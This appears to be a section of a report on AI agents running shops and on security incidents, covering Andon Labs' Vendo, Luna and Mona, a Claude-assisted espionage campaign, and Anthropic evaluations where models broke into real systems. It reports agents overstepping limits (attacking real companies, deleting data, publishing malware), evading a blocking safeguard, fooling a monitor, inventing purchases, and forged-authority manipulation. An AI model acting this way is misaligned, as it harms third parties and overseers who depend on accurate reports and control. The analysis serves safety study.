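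Six months after the newsroom trial, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break a newer Andon Labs agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that one of them forged a hotel letter that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected it, which suggests improvement against the trick that had beaten Seymour, although one letter is a weaker test than Long's persistence. Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That refusal may have been correct, because a customer has no right to close a shop, but testing whether an agent would lock out its owner requires the owner to make the request.

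Vendo still struggled to handle many orders at once. It lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, told Lichtenberg that the machine in Anthropic's office had been running so well that he did not think humans could do much better. If he is right, Graham's forecast has come true for office vending, at least as far as competence goes. But Petersson gave no accounts to support his claim, and he has a commercial interest in it. In September 2026 his company opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any business by itself.

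### Shops with human staff

After the first phase, in which Claudius lost money running a shop from an office fridge, Anthropic said that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better scaffolding and models could fix most of what had gone wrong. It added that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, only competitive with a human at a lower cost in some cases. Andon Labs has since opened two businesses in which agents manage people, an early test of the idea.

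The first is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna up to $100,000 to open a profitable store, though the founders said from the start that they did not expect to make much money. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026). It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and got the shop ready on time, but forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes the shop as both a retail outlet and a live experiment.

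Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. In August 2026 Luna became known as the first AI manager to fire someone, which overstates its role. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The human review does not fit well with Petersson's claim that his businesses have no human decision-makers.

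By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects accounts by two reporters who visited. One, from the local news site SFGate, had to buy a drink from Luna by telephone although a clerk stood at the counter. The clerk, Felix Carson, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna sent him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored it to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to pick up a coaster that was really an electrical cover in the floor. He still called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

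The second business is a café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, so the results are weak evidence about Claude. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Andon Labs reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". However, Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

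Running these shops was harder than the middle-management work in Anthropic's prediction. A middle manager works under someone who has already decided what the business sells and where, while Luna had to plan a shop from scratch. Its odd stock and empty aisles came from decisions an owner would normally make. But the agents also had trouble with routine management, such as making a rota, remembering a lateness policy and ordering food that the kitchen could use. They could do much of a manager's paperwork, but they relied on staff to know when to ignore their instructions.

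The trials have not yet met the condition about cost. In May, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, Tuutti reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving nothing for coffee, rent or wages. With so few customers, the café could not have afforded a human manager either.

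## Autonomous agents in real attacks and security incidents

In its June 2025 account of the first shop, Anthropic warned that criminals could live off agents' profits, AI systems could gather resources for themselves, and similar models could fail together. Claudius had also grown suspicious of Andon Labs over Sarah, a person Claudius had invented. Anthropic linked this suspicion to its alignment researchers' finding that models could be righteous and over-eager in ways that put legitimate businesses at risk.

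In the trials, an agent did briefly suspect an innocent partner. Claudius and Seymour Cash both favoured the onion contract, which gives a little support to the warning about shared failure, but that case involved only two agents in one business, and the warning is about failures spreading through an economy. The warnings about criminals and resources are extrapolation, since the first shop could not have financed anyone and Andon Labs found no power-seeking in its office agents.

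Within three months of that account, Anthropic caught people misusing Claude on a large scale to get secrets rather than money. They gave Claude work to carry out instead of putting it in charge.

### The espionage campaign

Graham described the case to two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025. His speech, written statement and answers appear in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that in mid-September Anthropic had detected a spying campaign by a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The group used Claude to target about 30 foreign governments and global companies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets, and Claude did most of the searching, breaking in and sorting through what it found. The operators got Claude to help partly by telling it that the work was ethical security testing.

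Anthropic estimated that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of the work. In his written statement, Graham added a preliminary estimate that Claude, under one human operator, had done the job of a ten-person team. He did not explain how the company arrived at either figure. Both describe how much labour the group saved rather than how much Claude could have done alone.

On that point, Graham named some important limits. Claude often hallucinated, inventing login details or reporting successes that had not happened, so the operators had to check its results. It needed a person's approval before it moved from scouting to attacking, used stolen credentials or took data out. It produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The operators kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Anthropic cited these hours as evidence of who the operators were, but they also suggest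 that the campaign still depended on people being at work.

Claudius worked under a similar arrangement, making many small decisions while people approved its purchases. But spying allows for more failure than running a shop, because a spy who tries 30 targets may be content to succeed with a few, while a shopkeeper who gets most orders wrong goes bankrupt. Agents can therefore be useful to attackers well before anyone could trust them with a shop.

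Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Automated systems flagged the activity, and people investigated. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts, warned the targets and worked with the authorities.

Graham wanted the government to test models quickly for abilities that affect national security, and Congress to establish in law the office that does this testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also wanted stronger channels for AI companies and the government to share information about threats, and he wanted the industry to give defenders good models and tools.

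He argued separately for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In a written answer after the hearing, he again listed three recommendations from his testimony, but he replaced tools for defenders with export controls, which he now called "the single most important structural safeguard". He reasoned that the group had been forced to use an American model, which let an American company catch it. This argument weakens as other models improve, and Graham wrote that many of those already available might soon be capable of such an attack. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

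Andrew Ogles, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the case was an early warning of AI systems that write and adapt attacks by themselves. Graham replied that attacks might grow in scale and models might become good enough to find new methods. Morgan Luttrell asked what would happen once AI removed people from the process, given that Anthropic had needed a person to uncover this campaign. Graham did not really answer the question, saying instead that he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI for defence.

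At the end, Ogles asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Graham said he feared that models would one day do things too sophisticated for the best humans to understand. He proposed using models to outpace the attackers, but people would then depend on defensive models that they understood no better.

In all of this, the danger came from people misusing a model. Graham did not mention Project Vend or the possibility of an agent acting against whoever deployed it.

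### The call for common standards

Graham did discuss that possibility on 23 July 2026, in the interview with Fox Business. The host, Maria Bartiromo, asked about the blackmail study, in which models from several other companies had behaved much as Claude did. Graham called it "a really good indicator" of capabilities that were only now becoming real. He had spent the previous six months on cybersecurity and was worried that models might break out of containment. He also said that progress might be speeding up, and that developers needed stronger safeguards and more testing when that happened.

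He therefore wanted the whole industry to agree with government on how to test models, and to publish the results so that people would know a model was safe before it was released. He did not say what the tests should contain, or what should happen to a model that failed them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his chief executive, Amodei, had been more specific a month earlier, calling for binding regulation that would block the release of unsafe models or require their withdrawal. Amodei also warned that "serious AI autonomy risks" might come soon.

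The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. That would give the industry common standards but leave out government, the partner Graham had stressed.

Two days before Graham's interview, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the interview, Graham urged developers to test agents before they reached the real world. The same day, Anthropic began to check its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had found that some of its tests had already let agents reach the real world.

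### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results of the search. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The models also ran without the safeguards that block such attacks in released versions, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

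Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it in less than an hour. The model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it realised they were real. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

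Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody approved the steps along the way. In that respect, these agents had more autonomy than those in the espionage campaign.

Over six weeks, Anthropic came to place more of the blame for the incidents on its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models' conduct. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own security but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September it called this willingness recklessness. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only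 on what Claude had said.

The change rested on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly affected what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The mistake therefore had less to do with missing information than with the model's persistence in trying to finish its task.

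The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had seemed the best behaved, but it continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test that deliberately gave it access. This weakens the faulty connection as an excuse. Anthropic has not yet published its assessment of the case.

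Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it now regrets releasing Mythos 5 without training it on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had tried the exercises, but there was weak evidence that they made the model lazier, and employees found a version trained without them much more usable. The same eagerness to please had made Claudius a poor shopkeeper, though the only losses there came from discounts and tungsten cubes.

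In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models did better but still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

These are Anthropic's judgements of its own models, and it has an incentive to find that they were merely reckless. But it published a harsher verdict than the one it began with, and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

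### Comparison with the shop

In all these cases, someone misinformed Claude about its situation. The journalists forged papers to get free goods, the spies lied about the purpose of their work, and Anthropic's testers repeated something they wrongly believed. Better checks on identity and authority would have helped against the journalists and the spies, but would have helped less with Mythos 5, which had good evidence of the truth and explained it away.

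The espionage campaign is a case of misuse. Claude did what its users wanted and other people were harmed, so the campaign is not evidence that agents disobey. The newsroom's forgeries were also a form of misuse, but in that case customers got an agent to act against the interests of its own business.

Like selling cubes at a loss and claiming to wear a blue blazer in Project Vend, the test incidents were errors by an agent that was trying to do its job. The shop could not show how much damage such an error can do when the agent has dangerous skills and can affect strangers. Anthropic cites a milder example of the same biased reasoning from a business simulation, in which Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

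None of the real incidents shows an agent turning on its owner. In the four test cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Of the evidence Graham has discussed, only the blackmail study, which was staged, bears directly on his example of an owner locked out of the company. But an agent might lock out an owner who interfered with its task, even if it had no aim of controlling the company. When researchers tested a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block, although only in simple ways.

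Graham's December proposals address some of these risks better than others. Sharing threat information and equipping defenders address misuse. Testing would have to catch an agent's errors or disloyalty, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not shown a risk of misconduct this serious.

The incidents are also the strongest support so far for the 2025 warning about similar models. Four Claude models, trained months apart, went wrong in related ways under the same faulty set-up. Anthropic then tested a monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that reads an agent's reasoning and actions after the event. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 had done, because it concluded from the agent's talk of a simulation that the activity was allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In Project Vend, Seymour Cash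 had also readily accepted Claudius's excuses for a refund.
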